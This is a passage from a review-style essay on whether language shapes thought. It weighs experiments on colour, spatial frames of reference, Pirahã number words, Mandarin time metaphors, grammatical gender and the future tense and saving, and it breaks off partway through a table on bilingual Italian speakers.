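Matching tasks may also fail to detect a change in how colours look. If a colour word altered the look of a square, it should also alter the look of an identical square beside it, so the two would still match. The same reasoning counts against an old story that El Greco painted elongated figures because an eye defect made people look elongated to him. The defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out. *Categorical perception meets El Greco* (Dubova and Goldstone, 2022) argues that categories can influence objects seen at the same time to different degrees, in which case the distortions need not cancel. Its argument is about categories in general, not differences between languages.

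Winawer and colleagues wrote that their data could not show whether words feed back into the visual areas of the brain or only affect a later stage, when people combine what they see with what they would call it. The thresholds favour the later stage, and the Greek result, which was the main evidence for the earlier one, is now in doubt. It is still uncertain whether the Russian advantage is real even as an effect on decisions. Settling this would take a larger experiment with slower and faster responders, colours matched for difficulty, and the digits and grids that the 2020 study left out.

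The evidence is best for memory. People remember a colour as closer to a named category than it was, and this shift grows with delay, as it should if they rely on the name when the image fades. The direction of the shift depends on the language. Berinmo and English speakers have different words to rely on, so they make different mistakes about the same colours. This meets Wolff and Holmes's condition that an effect of language should differ from one language to another, even if it is much less than Whorf had in mind. It is also very close to what Pinker described when he said that people remember an image and a word. He considered that banal, and perhaps it is as a fact about how any one person remembers colours, but it doesn't make the difference between Berinmo and English speakers banal.

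## Does language change how people reason about space, number and time?

Colour may be an unfair test of language's effects, because telling two hues apart is low-level perception. Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, concede that learning of any kind is least likely to matter at that level. Much of the later argument has therefore been about subjects that require more thought. The longest dispute is about how people keep track of where things are.

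### Left of the tree or north of it

English speakers usually describe small scenes from the standpoint of their own bodies, saying, for example, that the cup is to the left of the bowl. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, have no conventional way to say this. Their words for the left and right hand name parts of the body, not the region beside a bowl. They say instead that the cup is uphill or downhill of the bowl. The terms come from the slope of the land around Tenejapa, which falls from south to north, but people also use them on flat ground. In *Returning the tables* (2002), Levinson, Kita and colleagues describe a Tenejapan in an unfamiliar city at night who asked a companion whether the hot tap was the uphill or the downhill one.

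Stephen Levinson's group at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics calls such systems frames of reference and distinguishes three. A body-centred ("relative") description, such as "the ball is to the left of the chair", becomes false when the speaker walks round to the other side. A compass-based ("absolute") description, such as "north of the chair", stays true wherever the speaker stands. An "intrinsic" description, such as "at the chair's front", relies on the parts of the object itself. It also stays true when the speaker moves, but becomes false if somebody turns the chair.

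Pederson, Danziger and colleagues (1998), in *Semantic Typology and Spatial Conceptualization*, studied which frames of reference people use in 13 language communities. Pairs of speakers, separated by a screen, described photographs to each other. Several photographs differed only in which side of a tree a toy man stood on. Apart from intrinsic descriptions, Dutch and Japanese speakers used only body-centred terms, while speakers of Tzeltal, of Arrernte in Australia and of Longgu in the Solomon Islands used only compass-based ones. About half the communities used both.

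### Turning the tables

The best-known test of whether people also remember scenes in these terms uses toy animals. A participant looked at a row of three on a table, all facing left or all facing right. The experimenter removed them, waited 30 seconds and led the participant to a second table a few metres away, where the participant faced the opposite direction. The experimenter then handed over the animals and said, "Make it again, just the same."

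Suppose the animals faced north, to the participant's right. After the turn, north is on the left. Someone who remembered "facing right" will point the animals south, and someone who remembered "facing north" will point them to the left. Both answers are correct. Most participants thought the test was about the order of the animals, so they had little reason to plan an answer about direction.

Pederson and colleagues tested 115 adults, five times each. They left out ten who faced the animals the same way on every trial, for example always towards the window. Speakers of the three compass-based languages averaged 4.02 compass-based answers out of five, compared with 0.50 for Dutch and Japanese speakers.

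This difference is very large for research on the weak hypothesis, but Pederson and colleagues say they had not demonstrated the direction of causation. The Dutch and Japanese participants also had more schooling, and the other three groups lived in small traditional communities. Tamil, spoken in southern India, allows a comparison within one language, because most Tamil speakers around Madurai use either "left" and "right" or "north" and "south" for such scenes, but not both. With the toy animals, neither Tamil group showed a clear preference. In a harder task, participants saw object A beside B on one table and B beside C on the other, and had to work out how A and C were related. The 20 body-centred speakers and the 41 compass-based speakers differed reliably on this task, with each group favouring the frame it used in speech. But most of the body-centred speakers lived in the city and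 most of the others in villages, so this comparison doesn't separate language from surroundings either.

### Do the surroundings explain it?

Li and Gleitman think the participants' surroundings explain the difference better than their languages do. The Tzeltal participants had done the task outdoors near a large house, and the Dutch participants had done it in a laboratory. To test the effect of setting alone, they gave the task to students in Philadelphia who spoke only English. Ten students did it in a bare room with the blinds down, and nearly all gave body-centred answers. Another ten had the blinds up and could see the university library, and 20 more worked on a lawn among tall buildings. In both of these groups, about half the students gave body-centred answers and half gave compass-based ones. The difference from the blinds-down group was statistically significant for the students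 outdoors (p = 0.035) and just short of significant for those who could see the library (p = 0.056).

Li and Gleitman then put a toy pair of kissing ducks on each table. When the ducks stood to the student's right on both tables, students preserved left and right. When the ducks stood at the south end of both tables, most students preserved north and south. The experiment, with 20 students in each condition, reproduced both the Dutch and the Tzeltal patterns in English speakers.

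Levinson and colleagues replied that the Arrernte speakers had given their compass-based answers in a room without windows, which an explanation based on landmarks does not easily account for. They also tested 20 Dutch students outdoors, beside the tallest building in the city. These students averaged 0.60 compass-based answers out of five, compared with 0.55 for a sample of the earlier indoor participants. Levinson and colleagues suspected that Li and Gleitman had made the task too transparent. The Philadelphia students received the same three animals back, whereas the Dutch students had to pick the right three out of four, and 70% of the students with a view of landmarks had asked which kind of "same" the experimenter meant.

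Levinson and colleagues argued that a student who remembers "facing the ducks" is using an intrinsic description, which English speakers use all the time, rather than a compass direction. They repeated the version with the ducks at the south end and found the same result: an average of 3.8 out of five answers followed the ducks. When they made other students choose from four animals, the average fell to 1.0.

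The reply weakens the argument that surroundings explain the results, because the outdoor result failed to replicate and the Arrernte speakers had no landmarks to rely on. It answers the point about transparency less well. Levinson and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Tzeltal speakers had also received only three animals, so the most famous comparison, between Tzeltal and Dutch, used two versions of the task. The Arrernte and Longgu speakers chose from four and still gave compass-based answers, so the number of animals can't explain the whole difference. But if adding one animal can reverse Dutch students' answers, the task doesn't reveal a fixed way of remembering space.

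A more basic difficulty is that the instruction "just the same", like the lemon-squeezer question, has no single correct answer after the turn. Participants have to guess what the experimenter wants, and the way their neighbours talk about space is a sensible guide. The result would then show how people interpret an instruction, without implying that they find one frame easier to think in.

### Tasks with a right answer

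*Spatial Reasoning Skills in Tenejapan Mayans* (Li, Abarbanell and Papafragou, 2005) removed the ambiguity. The study tested 26 Tzeltal-speaking adults who knew little or no Spanish. Each memorised a card with two dots, covered it, carried it to a second table and picked the match from four copies turned in different directions. Some participants rotated the covered card with their bodies, so that left and right stayed the same. The others kept the card's compass direction constant as they turned. Lifting the cover showed whether they were right. If habits of speech made compass directions easier to remember, the compass group should have done better. It got 74% right and the body-centred group got 85%, a difference that could be chance.

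The same people then watched a ball move through a grid and had to retrace its path after turning round. The body-centred group did much better, and its lead grew as the paths became longer. We would expect the opposite if Tzeltal had made left and right less available to its speakers. However, people can also solve the rotated tasks intrinsically, by remembering where the dots or the path lie on the object they are holding, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate this strategy from the body-centred one.

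*Unraveling the contribution of left-right language on spatial perspective taking*, by Abarbanell and Li, describes a later experiment in which Tzeltal speakers sat in a swivel chair and watched someone hide a coin in a box to their left or right. The experimenter then spun them while they were blindfolded. The speakers found the coin more often when the boxes were attached to the chair and turned with them than when the boxes stayed on the floor.

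Haun and colleagues (2011), however, compared Dutch schoolchildren with Namibian ones whose language favours compass-based description, and found that the children struggled to switch and made more mistakes when told to use the frame they didn't normally use. In a reply to the published Tzeltal studies, Bohnemeyer and Levinson admit that there is "a certain amount of cross-talk" between the two camps. The tasks also differed, as the children had to rebuild a scene from memory in an unfamiliar way, while the Tzeltal adults kept track of something that moved with them. Abarbanell and Li conclude from their later work that the kind of task affects which frame people use more than their language does.

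Words for left and right do seem to help with the harder task of working out someone else's left and right. Abarbanell and Li tested 57 Tzeltal-speaking and 23 Spanish-speaking children aged 10 to 13 around Tenejapa. A toy sheep stood at the centre of a turntable with a box on each side of it, and the children had to find a coin after the turntable had been rotated out of their sight. Children who knew more about the words "left" and "right" did better with the boxes to the sheep's left and right. Children who know the words might simply be better at such puzzles, so the researchers also trained Tzeltal-speaking children to label the sheep's sides. This helped for a while, but training another group to gesture with their own corresponding body parts helped for longer. The words are therefore useful, but gestures can serve the same purpose.

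None of these versions of the animal task included verbal interference, so nobody knows how much of the original difference depends on people silently using phrases such as "noses to the north". Only two of the 16 Arrernte speakers reported using such labels for direction, but people don't always notice their own silent speech. The evidence supports a strong difference in preference when more than one answer is acceptable. The evidence for a difference in ability is mixed, and Tzeltal speakers can evidently reason well in a frame of reference that their language barely expresses.

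### Matching seven things without a word for seven

The contribution of words is easier to see with number, because some languages have no exact number words. The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have three words for quantity, which the psychologist Peter Gordon translated in 2004 as roughly "one", "two" and "many". Gordon gave at most seven adults a series of matching tasks. In the simplest, he laid out a row of batteries and asked the participant to lay out the same number. In others, the participant saw the objects only briefly, or watched nuts go into a can and had to say when the can was empty again. People did well with two or three objects and worse as the number grew. Their answers were still about right on average, but the spread of the answers grew in proportion to the number, which is the usual sign of estimation.

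Gordon took this as a rare case in which people cannot have a concept because their language has no words for it, which is close to the strong form of the hypothesis. Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson challenged his interpretation in 2008. They first asked Pirahã speakers to describe growing and shrinking sets of objects. Speakers used the supposed word for "one" only for a single object when the sets grew, but some used it for as many as six when the sets shrank from ten. The word seems to mean something like "few", so the language may not even have a word for exactly one.

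Frank and colleagues then gave 14 adults matching tasks with spools of thread and balloons, using sets of four to ten. When participants could see the spools, they almost always laid out the same number of balloons, even when the spools were unevenly spaced and copying the length of the row would not work. They made mistakes when the experimenter hid the spools before they responded, when they had to lay their row at right angles to the spools, and when the experimenter dropped the spools one by one into a can.

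The contrast between these tasks supports treating number words as a tool. When the spools were visible, the Pirahã participants matched them exactly, putting down seven balloons for seven spools, which indicates that people can grasp exact equality without number words. Once the spools were out of sight, participants had to remember the quantity, and without a compact label like "seven" they fell back on an estimate. Wolff and Holmes call this kind of effect augmentation, and Ünal and Papafragou (2016) likewise describe language as an extra medium in which people can store what they have perceived.

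People can match a row by placing a balloon beside each spool until no spool is left over, without thinking about the size of the set, so success at this task may not show that they have a concept of seven. The success itself is also disputed. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the simple matching task in 2012 and found, as Gordon had, that Pirahã speakers made errors above three. They suggested that people in the village where Frank and colleagues worked had done better because they had earlier been trained with invented number words. If so, matching without number words is harder than the 2008 study implied. Both sides agree that errors appear when the task requires memory.

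The Pirahã also have little money and little schooling, and either might matter more than their vocabulary. Two other studies make that less likely. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues worked with deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional sign language and communicated through gestures they had made up. These adults earned and spent money in a society that counts, but they did not reliably match sets larger than three. In 2012 Frank and other colleagues gave matching tasks to English speakers who had to repeat a stream of speech aloud at the same time. These people knew what seven is, but while repeating the speech they began to estimate as the Pirahã had. An equally difficult second task that didn't involve words did not have this effect.

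Blocking number words therefore removes the English speakers' advantage, just as the digits removed the Russian speakers' advantage with blues. The effect is much more substantial here, since it can determine whether someone gets the right answer. *Linguistic diversity and theory in psychological science* (Coventry, 2026) cites the Pirahã as part of the "compelling" evidence that the language people speak influences what they do. This seems right for remembering large quantities, but it doesn't follow that counting changes how people perceive a set. People who can count can still estimate, and they do so as soon as they can't use number words.

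### Is next month below this one?

In Mandarin, last month is literally "the month above" and next month "the month below". English speakers mostly use horizontal words for time, as in "the weeks ahead". In 2001 the psychologist Lera Boroditsky reported that this difference in wording affects how quickly people judge which of two times is earlier. She tested 26 English speakers and 20 Mandarin speakers who also knew English. They first answered questions about pictures arranged horizontally, such as one worm ahead of another, or vertically, such as one ball above another, and then said whether a sentence like "March comes earlier than April" was true. English speakers answered faster after the horizontal pictures, and Mandarin speakers after the vertical ones.

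All the sentences were in English, so Boroditsky concluded that Mandarin had left a lasting habit of thought and not just an effect of preparing to speak it. She also found that English speakers behaved like the Mandarin speakers after one short training session in talking about time vertically. This suggests that the habit is not very deep.

Other researchers could not reproduce the main finding. In 2007 David January and Edward Kako reported six failed attempts with English speakers, and Jenn-Yeu Chen reported four more that compared English and Chinese speakers. Chen also estimated that Chinese writers use horizontal expressions for time more often than vertical ones. This weakens the linguistic half of the claim as well, because vertical words for time are optional in Mandarin.

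Boroditsky and her colleagues returned to the question in 2011 with a simpler task. People saw two photographs, for example of the same actor at different ages, and pressed one of two keys to show whether the second was earlier or later. Mandarin speakers responded faster when the "earlier" key was above the "later" key than when it was below. English speakers showed no such difference. In another study that year, Orly Fuhrman and colleagues found that speakers of both languages arrange time from left to right. People with better Mandarin were more likely to arrange it vertically, and bilinguals did so more often when tested in Mandarin than in English.

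The earlier claim was that Mandarin speakers think of time vertically. The current claim is that they are more likely than English speakers to do so, and that both groups also think of time as running from left to right. The original method has not held up. Using photographs was an improvement because participants did not have to read sentences about time, but none of these experiments kept them from silently using words. The bilingual result suggests that at least part of the effect depends on which language is active at that moment.

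Writing direction is another possible cause. Books in Taiwan are often printed with text running from top to bottom, while those in mainland China mostly use left to right. In 2012 Benjamin Bergen and Ting Ting Chan Lau asked people to lay out cards showing stages such as a tadpole, a froglet and a frog. English speakers always went from left to right and mainland Chinese participants mostly did, but Taiwanese participants were as likely to go from top to bottom as from left to right. Both Chinese groups talk about "the month above", so the difference between them can't come from that expression.

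Speakers in Pormpuraaw, an Aboriginal community in Australia, describe space with compass directions and, as one might predict, reportedly place the past to the east and the future to the west. But *No Metaphorical Timeline in Gesture and Cognition Among Yucatec Mayas* reports that Yucatec Maya speakers, who also prefer compass-based description, do not lay time out along such an axis. Tzeltal speakers have expressions that place the future uphill, but *Time and Space in Tzeltal* reports that this shows up only weakly when they put events in order without words. How people talk about space, or even about time, is evidently not enough to predict how they will arrange time in space.

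### Objects and events with and without words

The most recent of these comparisons, also between English and Mandarin, includes the verbal interference that the time studies lacked. English grammar distinguishes objects from substances. Speakers can say "a vase" or "three vases", but not "three clays" for three lumps of clay. Mandarin nouns don't mark this distinction. English verbs also tend to indicate whether an action reached its natural end. "I fixed the car" means the car now works, but a comparable Mandarin verb can leave that open. Lee and Papafragou (2026), in *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically*, asked whether English speakers therefore distinguish more sharply between objects and substances, and between "bounded" and unbounded events. Bounded events have a natural endpoint, such as folding a handkerchief, while unbounded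 ones, such as waving it, do not.

They ran five experiments online, each with a new group of 46 to 48 speakers of each language. Participants saw two images or two videos and said whether they were identical, a question with a right answer. When the two differed, the second was either the first with two parts swapped or a different fragment of the same image or video, depending on the experiment. An object or a bounded event has distinct parts in a set arrangement, so changes to it should be easier to notice. If grammar creates this advantage, it should be larger for English speakers.

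| What people compared | Second task | Advantage for objects or bounded events | Difference between languages in that advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image and a rearranged copy | None | Yes | No (p = 0.90) |
| A video and a rearranged copy | None | Yes | No (p = 0.76) |
| Two fragments of an image | None | Yes | No (p = 0.45) |
| Two fragments of a video | None | Yes | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Two fragments of a video | Repeating four digits aloud | Yes | No (p = 0.94) |

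Both groups showed the advantage every time. With fragments of images, for example, people correctly said "different" for 77% of objects and 55% of substances. The size of the advantage differed between the languages only for fragments of video, where the odds of a correct answer were about 20 times higher for bounded than for unbounded events among English speakers, and about 7 times higher among Mandarin speakers. When new participants did the same task while repeating digits aloud, this difference between the languages disappeared.

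Lee and Papafragou think that people silently described the fragments to make sense of them. In an earlier study, which used the larger set of videos that these came from, English speakers nearly always described the bounded events with verbs that imply an endpoint, but Mandarin speakers used descriptions without one more than half the time. The results with digits fit this account. When people repeated digits, the advantage for bounded events was about 16-fold in both groups, which is much closer to the earlier English figure than to the Mandarin one. It looks as though the Mandarin descriptions had obscured a difference that their speakers could otherwise see, and repeating digits stopped people from silently describing the events.

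Some of this shift could be chance, because different people took part with and without the digits. Lee and Papafragou also had no wordless second task like the grids in the Russian experiment, but distraction alone would more likely have blurred the contrast between bounded and unbounded events than sharpened it for Mandarin speakers. The Mandarin speakers also knew some English, rating themselves 5.7 out of 10 on average. This might have hidden small differences in the other experiments, although neither their proficiency nor their time abroad affected their results.

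## Do grammatical gender and the future tense affect judgement and behaviour?

Two of the best-known claims for the weak hypothesis are that a noun's gender affects how people think about the thing it names, and that a language's future tense affects how much its speakers save. Both claims are based on obligatory features of grammar.

### The gender of a key

Many languages assign every noun to a class called a gender. The word for "woman" is usually feminine and the word for "man" masculine, but the gender of words for objects is largely arbitrary. The word for "key" is masculine in German (*der Schlüssel*) and feminine in Spanish (*la llave*), while the word for "bridge" is feminine in German (*die Brücke*) and masculine in Spanish (*el puente*). Speakers can't ignore gender, because articles and often adjectives have to match it.

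In a 2003 book chapter, Lera Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips described an experiment, conducted in English, in which German and Spanish speakers wrote down adjectives for such objects. English speakers then rated the adjectives as masculine or feminine. According to Begley's *What's in a Word*, German speakers described keys as hard, heavy, jagged and metal, while Spanish speakers described them as golden, intricate, little and lovely. According to Newser's *A Rose by Any Other Name Might Smell Manly*, German speakers chose "fragile" and "elegant" for bridges, while Spanish speakers chose "strong" and "sturdy".

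These lists made the experiment famous, but the researchers never published it in full. Mickan and colleagues (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, tried to reproduce the effect by asking people for word associations and by timing how quickly people recognised a word after seeing a related one. Neither attempt succeeded, and they suspected that the original result came from chance or from some undocumented detail of the procedure.

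Larger studies have provided little more evidence for the effect. *Grammatical gender and linguistic relativity* (Samuel, Cole and Eacott, 2019) describes two that did not find it, one that collected adjectives from about 600 people and another with more than 1,000 participants. In 2017 Boroditsky and other colleagues found it only when they ignored each person's first adjective and counted the second and third. Samuel and colleagues suggest that people may have turned to the noun's gender for ideas after giving their most natural description.

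### How the task affects the answer

Samuel and colleagues reviewed 43 pieces of research with a total of 5,895 participants. They judged whether each result supported an effect of grammatical gender on how people think of things. Weighted by the number of people tested, 32% of the evidence supported an effect, 24% was mixed and 43% gave no support. The results differed greatly between tasks, and the table shows four of these tasks.

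| Task | Support | Mixed | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a man's or a woman's voice for an object | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Give an object a sex or a human name | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| Press a key for a word's colour, when the same key also stands for "male" or "female" | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| List or rate an object's properties | 3% | 23% | 75% |

Without the first two tasks, the overall rate of support falls from 32% to 11%. In both tasks, participants answer a question with no right answer, such as whether a bed would speak in a man's or a woman's voice. Italian speakers who learned at school that *letto* is masculine can easily use that to decide. Their answer would then reflect their knowledge of grammar, and they might not think of beds as manly at any other time. The same problem arose with the lemon squeezers and the toy animals.

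Samuel and colleagues also question whether "masculine" and "feminine" are more than labels. Grammarians could have called the two classes "x" and "y" without changing how anyone speaks Spanish. If English speakers thought of 3, 5 and 7 as weirder than 2, 4 and 6 because they call them "odd", few people would regard this as an important effect of language on thought. But Spanish speakers could also notice, without any schooling, that women and tables take the same article. An association learned this way would still come from the language, even if it were weak.

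Some of the differences between studies fit that explanation. Support was more common for languages with two genders (43%) than for languages with three (16%), perhaps because the match between gender and sex is usually closer when there is no neuter. It was also more common for animals and other living things (50%) than for objects (27%). Support was about as common when people took the test in a language with grammatical gender (29%) as in one without it (32%). Thinking for speaking predicts that the test language should matter, and Kousta and colleagues' work with Italian-English bilinguals suggests that it does.

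The review's percentages count verdicts, not effect sizes, so a study too small to detect an effect counts as "no support". Almost all the tasks (98%) involved words in some way, so the review can't show what would happen without them. Even so, it has changed how confidently one can claim that grammatical gender affects how speakers think of objects. In 2016 Bassetti and Nicoladis wrote, in *Research on grammatical gender and thought in early and emergent bilinguals*, that speakers tend to think of objects as more masculine or feminine in line with the grammatical gender of their nouns. Brand, Preininger and colleagues, in *Feminine fox, not so feminine box*, describe the evidence as highly dependent on task and context.

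Gender may have more influence when people have to imagine a thing as a person. Begley reports Boroditsky's finding that in 85% of artistic depictions of ideas such as death and victory, the figure's sex matches the gender of the noun. German artists tend to paint Death as a man, while Russian artists tend to paint it as a woman. An artist has to choose a sex for the figure and can take it from the noun's gender. But artists also copy earlier artists, so many of these paintings may follow a tradition that the grammar influenced only once, if at all.

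### Masculine words for people

In words for people, grammatical gender can indicate sex. In German, *Politikerinnen* are female politicians, but *Politiker* can be either male politicians or politicians in general, a use linguists call the generic masculine. In 2001 Dagmar Stahlberg, Sabine Sczesny and Friederike Braun asked 90 people to name celebrities. Those who read a masculine plural in the instructions named fewer women than those who read a form that also mentioned women.

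Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeated this experiment in twelve labs in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, with a final sample of 2,697 participants. The participants thought the study was about their knowledge of the media. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five wordings. Participants then named up to three people in each of six categories: singers, athletes, politicians, television hosts, writers and actors. The researchers counted the women among the answers.

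| Wording | Example | Women named, relative to the generic masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Generic masculine | *Politiker* | 1.0 |
| Neutral | "persons in the domain of politics" | 1.2 |
| Word pair | *Politikerinnen und Politiker* | 1.4 |
| Gender star | *Politiker\*innen* | 1.6 |
| Capital I inside the word | *PolitikerInnen* | 2.0 |

The closest comparison with the 2001 study used the same three wordings and four categories, and included 1,479 people who each gave 12 names. On average, they named 2.5 women after the generic masculine, 3.6 after the word pair and 5.5 after the form with the capital I. The difference between the generic masculine and the other two forms combined was 0.84 standard deviations, larger than the 0.59 in the original study. All twelve labs found a difference in the same direction.

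Some participants thought the instructions asked them to name only one sex. Of the people who read capital-I forms such as *PolitikerInnen*, which differs from the feminine plural only in its capital I, 8% named only women. Of those who read the generic masculine, 12% named only men. Most of the people who named only one sex said this was why. When Brohmer and colleagues excluded the 127 people who had misunderstood, the generic masculine no longer differed reliably from the neutral wording. But the three wordings that mention women still produced more women's names than the masculine or neutral wording.

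This effect is far better established than the one on keys and bridges. Masculine nouns only partly explain why people named mostly men, since they did so even after the neutral wording. Brohmer and colleagues can't tell whether the inclusive forms brought women to mind automatically or participants thought they ought to include some.

It is less clear that the result supports the weak hypothesis, because all the participants spoke German and only the wording of their instructions differed. Pinker's list of banal effects already includes the influence of a sentence's wording. To show an effect of German itself, researchers would need evidence that German speakers think of women less often than speakers of a language without gendered nouns do, even when nobody has just given them a masculine word. But that comparison would lose the German experiment's main strength, random assignment, which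 made it unlikely that the five groups differed much in upbringing or politics. Two populations with different languages probably differ in both.

### Saving and the future tense

The economist Keith Chen made a much bolder claim in 2013, based on a classification of 129 languages by whether they require a future tense in predictions. An English speaker who predicts rain has to say something like "it will rain tomorrow", but a Dutch speaker can say *morgen regent het*, "tomorrow it rains". Chen excluded plans and schedules because English also allows the present tense for them, as in "the train leaves at seven".

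Speakers of languages like Dutch were 31% more likely to have saved money in a given year and had accumulated 39% more wealth by retirement. They were also 24% less likely to smoke, 29% more likely to be physically active and 13% less likely to be obese. Chen reported the pattern within countries as well, among households with similar demographics. Coventry still cited these figures in October 2026 as evidence that language influences behaviour.

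Chen proposed two explanations, which both rely on the fact that people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists call this discounting and often describe it with the formula

value now = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

where a larger *k* means a less patient person. With a *k* of 0.1 per week, £100 in ten weeks is worth 100/(1 + 1), or £50, today. Chen's first explanation is that a separate future tense makes the future feel further away. If ten weeks feel like 15, the reward is worth only £40.

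The second explanation is that a future tense makes people more precise about when things will happen. This would reduce saving because of the shape of the formula. Suppose a person is vague about the date of a payment and treats now and in 20 weeks as equally likely. The payment is worth £100 now and about £33 in 20 weeks, so the average is about £67, while a payment definitely due in ten weeks is worth only £50. Vagueness therefore makes the reward more attractive, and a grammar that removed it would make people less willing to wait.

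Experiments have given little support to either explanation. Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Language and economic behaviour*, count at least eight experiments that offered people the same rewards in the present or the future tense, as in "you get $10" and "you will get $10", and found no significant difference in their choices. In two studies, speakers of languages like Dutch judged future events to be further away than speakers of languages like English did, the opposite of what Chen's first explanation predicts. The second explanation has some support, since one of these studies found that speakers of languages like Dutch varied more in where they placed future events.

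### Why 129 languages are not 129 tests

The original correlation also has a statistical problem. Dutch, German, Swedish and Norwegian all allow the present tense in predictions, but they descend from one ancestral language, and their speakers live in neighbouring, prosperous countries with many similar institutions. If one ancestral community happened to be thrifty and to lack a future tense, a dozen descendant languages could show the same combination today. An analysis that treats those languages as independent would count one coincidence a dozen times, which could make it look like strong evidence.

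In 2015 Seán Roberts, James Winters and Chen himself reanalysed the data to account for the languages' shared history and geography. The link between tense and saving generally weakened. It was no longer statistically significant in their strictest tests, although it survived several others. The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky, in *Language, Thought, and Reality*, reports that the result did not hold in his reanalysis once he accounted properly for uncertainty. He also shows that the usual methods can easily produce evidence for absurd effects of language. Such surveys may include many thousands of people, but grammar varies only from language to language, so adding more Dutch speakers provides little new evidence about the effect of Dutch grammar.

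### Do people who say "will" save less?

Chen's data show which language people speak, but not how often they use the future tense. Robertson and colleagues measured this directly in 113 English speakers and 122 Dutch speakers. They gave participants sentences with an unfinished verb, such as "It RAIN tomorrow", and asked them to complete each one as though speaking to a close friend. The participants then made 84 choices between imaginary sums of money, such as £7.50 now or £10 in two months, which the researchers used to estimate each person's *k*.

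The English speakers used a plain future tense in 59% of their answers and the Dutch speakers in 33%. The English speakers who used it more were slightly more patient, with a correlation of −0.20 between future tense use and discounting. If Chen were right, they should have been less patient. A second study with 301 English speakers and 305 Dutch speakers also found a negative correlation among the English speakers (−0.15). Neither study found a reliable correlation among the Dutch speakers.

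In the second study, the English speakers discounted more than the Dutch speakers overall, as Chen would have predicted. But the future tense probably doesn't explain this if the people who use it most discount least. Robertson and colleagues think that "will" expresses certainty more than distance in time. In earlier research, people rated statements in the future tense as about 70–80% certain and statements with words like "may" as about 30–40% certain. A reward that seems more certain is more worth waiting for. Dutch speakers can also use the plain present, which may sound even more certain, so their future tense may not have the same effect.

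Robertson and colleagues suggest that English speakers might be less patient because their grammar often leads them to use words like "may" and "might". These studies didn't test that idea. If it were right, language would still be linked to saving, but not for the reason Chen gave.

The title of their paper claims that using the future tense "causes" less discounting, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants chose which tense to use, and people who are confident about the future may both say "will" more often and be happier to wait for £10. The correlations account for only about 2–4% of the variation in discounting among English speakers. These speakers also used a plain present tense in only 6–7% of their answers. Most of the remaining answers contained other words that express certainty or doubt, so the English results mainly compare "it will rain" with sentences like "it may rain",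 whereas Chen's claim is about "it will rain" and "it rains". The studies therefore undermine his prediction but don't directly test the contrast behind it.

### Separating a language from its speakers' lives

Pepinsky uses the term "Whorfian socioeconomics" for research that attributes large social differences to grammar, such as research on whether grammatical gender makes speakers more sexist. As with formal pronouns and formal manners, the effects of a language are hard to separate from those of the culture its speakers share. French speakers in France have also attended French schools and live under French laws, and either could affect their savings or their attitudes to women. Studies of language models face a similar problem, since texts in different languages come from different cultures.

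Comparing people within one country removes some of these differences. Robertson and colleagues cite a study of Switzerland in which German-speaking households saved more, smoked less and relied less on credit than French-speaking ones. Differences in national government or currency can't explain the result, because the households share both. But the two language regions may still differ in customs, local policies and schooling.

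Researchers can also randomly assign bilinguals to be tested in one of their languages, so that the two groups should be alike on average. In one such experiment, speakers of both Estonian and Russian were more supportive of an environmental tax when interviewed in Estonian, which doesn't require a future tense. Pepinsky objects that a language is a "bundled treatment", because changing the language changes many features together. For example, Russian has gendered pronouns and six grammatical cases, whereas Estonian has no gendered pronouns and fourteen cases. The experiment might therefore show an effect of switching languages, but it can't show that the future tense is responsible. It also can't detect a lasting habit that bilinguals carry from one language into the other.

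Using many pairs of languages weakens the first objection, since the other differences vary from pair to pair. In 2023 Ian Ayres and colleagues randomly assigned bilinguals from 12 language pairs to one of their two languages, and found that they discounted future rewards less in the one that doesn't require a future tense. Robertson and colleagues call this perhaps the strongest evidence for Chen's prediction. But this is one of the two studies in which speakers of languages that don't require a future tense judged future events to be further away, so even if the effect is real, its cause is unknown.

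A more precise method is to change one feature within a single language, as Brohmer and colleagues did with German nouns and the eight experiments did with tense. The participants and the rest of the language stay the same, so any difference must come from the wording. But this tests the effect of reading a few sentences, whereas the weak hypothesis is usually about the effect of speaking a language for years.

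Pepinsky thinks the question could only be settled by raising babies in languages that differ in a single feature. This would be unethical and practically impossible. Teaching adults an invented language is a much smaller version of this experiment. Boroditsky taught English speakers one called Gumbuzi, and Newser reports that after a day in the lab they perceived objects in line with its arbitrary genders. Gumbuzi has no schools or traditions that could explain this result. But the participants had just learned which objects belonged together and may have used that knowledge to answer, as Italian speakers may use grammatical gender when they choose a voice for a bed.

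## Does a bilingual person decide differently in another language?

Testing bilinguals in both their languages avoids many of the cultural differences that complicate comparisons between populations, because each person has had a single upbringing. It can also show whether an effect of language outlasts its use. If a language directs attention only while someone is using it, as in thinking for speaking, the effect should appear in that language and disappear in the other, whereas a lasting habit should persist in both. A difference between a bilingual's two languages therefore points to a temporary effect. Finding no difference could mean a lasting habit or no effect at all, and researchers need monolingual speakers of each language to tell which.

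### Giraffes, skunks and leopards

*When Skunks are Similar to Giraffes and When They Are Not* (Kousta, Vinson and Vigliocco, 2007) made this comparison for grammatical gender. In Italian, the words for giraffe and skunk are feminine and the word for leopard is masculine. Participants named pictures of 27 animals, which appeared so quickly that people sometimes said the wrong name. In such slips, the wrong word is usually similar in meaning to the right one. If sharing a gender makes two animals seem more alike, an Italian speaker who misnames the giraffe should be more likely to say "skunk" than an English speaker is.

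The researchers discarded slips between words that sound similar, because Italian words of the same gender often sound alike. They also gave each English word the gender of its Italian translation, so the English slips show how often the genders would match if gender had no influence. The table gives the share of slips that kept the same gender when people named each animal with a single word.

| Speakers | Naming in English | Naming in Italian |
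|---|---|---|
| Monolinguals (26 English, 25 Italian) | 32% | 66% |
| Italian-English bilinguals (29) | 35% | 59% |

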